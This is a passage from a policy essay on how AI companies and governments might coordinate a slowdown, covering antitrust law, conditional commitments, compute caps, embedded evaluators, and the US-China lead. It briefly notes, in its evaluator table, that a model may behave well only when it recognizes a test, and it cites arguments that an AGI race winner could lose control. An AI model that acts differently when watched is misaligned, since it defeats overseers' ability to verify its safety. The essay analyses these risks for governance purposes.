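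The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views on whether such a limit needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and feared that if safety could excuse harm to competition, other social goals would soon be used the same way. One respondent wanted the government to regulate AI development in advance, arguing that the major developers had already proven they lack the incentive to keep it safe.

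The experts suggested that the Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. But such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing. The agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, don't bind private plaintiffs either. The agencies were updating them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

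Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. A company that registers a joint research venture can avoid triple damages, though this protection generally doesn't extend to agreements that restrict members' other research. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defense. It also gives those companies a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. A president who wanted a slowdown could try to use the act without waiting for Congress.

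Trump doesn't seem to want an antitrust exemption. In October his administration dismissed the companies' request for one as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time the subscribers sued. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

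Critics of the administration are suspicious too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Their suspicion seems reasonable if the companies want to set their own pace in private, but much less so if the government sets the limit and the companies only have to obey it. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The companies could therefore openly campaign for a speed limit that they might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.

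### What the companies would promise

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow or stop if named rivals do the same. Anthropic and Hassabis have both said something close to this. Such a promise suits a Stag Hunt, where each company prefers to stop if the others do, and the company making it gives up nothing if the others refuse.

Companies can keep such promises without ever slowing down. If Anthropic will stop when OpenAI stops, and OpenAI will stop when Anthropic stops, neither breaks its promise by continuing. They need a common start date. Each could give a neutral body a signed commitment that takes effect for everyone when the last company signs. Many treaties work this way, coming into force once a set number of countries have ratified them.

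If every frontier company has to sign the agreement, the least willing one, which at the moment would probably be Meta, can veto it. The agreement could instead take effect once the signatories held, say, 80% of frontier computing power, but then Meta could take their customers while they paused. The signatories might accept that risk if Meta were a year behind them, but not if it were a month behind.

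Cravath (2026) notes that Anthropic's revised scaling policy no longer commits the company to delaying dangerous research unilaterally if it believes it lacks a significant lead. This condition works badly in a close race, because if two companies were level and both had this policy, neither would have to delay.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was close to AGI. Unusually, this promise could have ended a race between two companies without requiring the rival to promise anything. It would not have halted AGI development, since its purpose was to help somebody finish AGI safely.

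The promise depended on OpenAI admitting that a rival was ahead and careful enough to deserve help. It's hard to imagine OpenAI saying that about Anthropic, whose founders left because they wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. The suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, could also apply to several companies at once, including OpenAI, and then nobody would know who should help whom. OpenAI planned to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but an agreement by one competitor to leave the market and help another is an obvious target for an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI has since dropped the promise, so it no longer matters much in practice.

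A cap on computing power is the easiest limit to check. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. If the cap were $10^{26}$ operations and each chip performed $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days, while 10,000 chips would need more than nine months. Inspectors who can find only very large clusters would therefore catch the fast violations, which would benefit a cheater the most.

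But better algorithms weaken a cap on training. Such a cap also does little about recursive self-improvement, because a company could stay under it and still have thousands of AI agents doing research on other chips.

A limit on research automation would address this directly, either by capping the computing power used for AI research or by imposing Amodei's waiting period, which Mowshowitz describes as a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Compliance with such limits is harder to measure, because the same chips and the same model can switch between serving customers and serving researchers. A waiting period also needs a date on which the model was finished. Training produces usable intermediate versions, so a company could use one for research and declare the final version finished weeks later. Detecting this would require someone inside the company.

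### What embedded evaluators can verify

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would get offices, access badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting them. Amodei wants the evaluators to check that companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess training processes as well as finished models. He considers embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

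How much they could verify depends on the promise.

| What a company says | Could an embedded evaluator check it? |
|---|---|
| "We have not started our next pretraining run" | Usually, because a large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks and many employees know about it |
| "We waited 14 days before using the model for research" | Mostly, from access logs, if everyone agrees when the model was finished |
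| "AI agents use only a fifth of our research computing power" | Partly, because someone must decide what counts as research |
| "We have reported every serious incident" | Partly, because the evaluator may miss whatever the company's own monitoring misses |
| "Our next model is aligned" | Not reliably, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test |
| "Nobody else is ahead of us in secret" | No, unless the other companies admit evaluators too |

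Evaluators are therefore much better at checking whether a company has slowed down than whether its models are safe. This favors a pause that ends on a fixed date over one that lasts until models are safe, because evaluators cannot currently settle that question, however much access they have.

Evaluators don't need to catch every violation immediately. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could sustain a slower pace as long as cheating stayed hidden for no more than about five months. If evaluators had a 30% chance each month of noticing a forbidden training run, they would take a little over three months on average to find it, and the run would have about a 17% chance of staying hidden for five months. Evaluators with badges and laptops would probably do considerably better than 30%, at least for a run at their own company's main sites. A project that a company ran through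 a contractor abroad would be harder to find.

Finding a violation also achieves little unless evaluators can tell someone. If they report only to the company that admitted them, its rivals have no more reason to trust it than before. If they tell one company about another's training plans, the subscribers' lawyers could accuse the evaluators of helping a cartel coordinate. They would be safer giving the details to a regulator and telling rivals only whether the company had kept to the limit.

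Under a voluntary scheme, a company could also expel its evaluators. Rivals would notice, which is useful, but they would have to guess whether the company was cheating or had some other dispute with them.

### How far ahead the democracies are

Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese ones. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In his view, democracies can therefore slow down only by the length of their lead, and any further slowdown requires an agreement with China.

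Estimates of that lead in late 2026 vary widely. Amodei said it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

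These comparisons leave out unreleased models. When Anthropic holds back a new model, the gap between public models shrinks even though Anthropic's real lead hasn't changed. A government that watched only released models could wrongly conclude that holding back releases was letting China catch up.

Under Amodei's rule, even a short lead would be long enough for the modest steps companies are considering. By Lifland's estimates, a three-month lead would leave time for more than 30 delays like Anthropic's. It would also be long enough for the roughly two-month delay that a legal waiting period might cause to the full automation of AI research, but not for the longer delay to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. None of the estimated leads is long enough for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks might be necessary.

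Open-weight models are a problem for a halt even for someone who doesn't care which country leads. If every closed frontier company halted for six months while an open-weight developer three months behind carried on at its old speed, then after three months anybody could download a model about as good as the best public one had been at the start, and nobody could recall it. By the end of the halt there might be a better one. A halt meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of everybody's hands therefore has to cover open-weight developers, wherever they are.

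### Whether a slower America means a slower China

Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese companies keep going at the same speed whatever American ones do. But they learn from American companies. Let $L$ be the American lead in months. Suppose that for every month American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose a fraction $f$ of a month because they have less to copy. Each month of slowdown then uses up only $1 - f$ months of the lead, so the longest affordable slowdown is

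$$\frac{L}{1 - f}.$$

With a six-month lead, that is six months if $f$ is zero and a year if $f$ is one half.

The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is partly about $f$. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

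Officials usually stress distillation to show that China competes unfairly. But if they are right that Chinese companies depend on it, that is also a reason to worry less about slowing down, because companies that depend on copying will struggle to overtake the companies they copy. I would not rely too heavily on this argument, though.

 Chinese companies could go on learning for months from models that are already public, and they have capable researchers of their own.

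China's shortage of chips may matter more than the gap between American and Chinese models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, the country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and try more experiments at once. If that is right, the United States could give up a few months of its lead and still progress faster than China afterward. Anthropic itself calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and credits democracies with a substantial lead in it, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that measures the lead only in months.

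Parrack considers a weakness in the nine-to-one figure, that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8, less than twice as much as a single Chinese project with one. Antitrust law is one thing that could keep the American companies from pooling their computing power. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed during a slowdown.

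Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, it isn't obvious that the country that built it would still be in control.

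### Making a deal with Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI, but their talks have not limited its development. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The American public might welcome a more ambitious deal. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

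Countries can verify some things without each other's cooperation. Satellites can spot large data centers, and a cluster of 100,000 modern chips draws well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Export records and spies can help count chips. But none of this shows whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Checking that would require each country to admit inspectors or accept monitoring devices on its chips, and either could expose commercial and military secrets.

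An agreement with China would therefore probably have to be cruder than one between American companies. A cap on large training runs might be verifiable, but a 14-day wait before using a new model for research would be almost impossible to check from outside. China is unlikely to give American evaluators the badges and laptops they would need to check from inside.

### Whether the race is worth winning

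In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model for RAND, countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and can be expected to race as long as the advantage of being first outweighs the harm from misalignment. A government that believes it is in this situation will see an offer to slow down as a trick or a mistake.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing serves neither country's interests. They say it makes catastrophe much more likely, including through nuclear instability, and leaves too little time for safety research to work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits at much lower risk.

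Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a related criticism in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued against the "entente" strategy, which Amodei had endorsed, in which a coalition of democracies gains a decisive lead in AI and then offers other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperate. Tegmark thinks this fails because nobody knows how to control AGI, so whoever wins the race loses control along with everybody else. He expects the American and Chinese governments to restrain their own companies once they understand this, because neither wants a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it.

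The disagreement is mostly a factual one about whether the winner can control AGI. If the winner can control it and use it to dominate everyone else, the incentives in the RAND model are roughly right. Otherwise, Tegmark is right that there is nothing to win. Governments can race without settling the question, as long as they believe that their rival thinks AGI is worth winning.

Such beliefs have been badly wrong before. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, captured documents showed that the German program was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else kept working on it. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and some forecasts gave the Soviet Union hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs in 1961 revealed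 only a handful, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because China's progress is real. Anyone can download and test Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas outsiders couldn't test Soviet missiles. China's intentions are much harder to observe. Good Chinese models don't prove that Beijing is determined to build superintelligence, or that it would reject a limit that also bound the United States. American leaders who say China would never slow down are guessing how it would respond to such an offer, which Trump has shown no wish to make.
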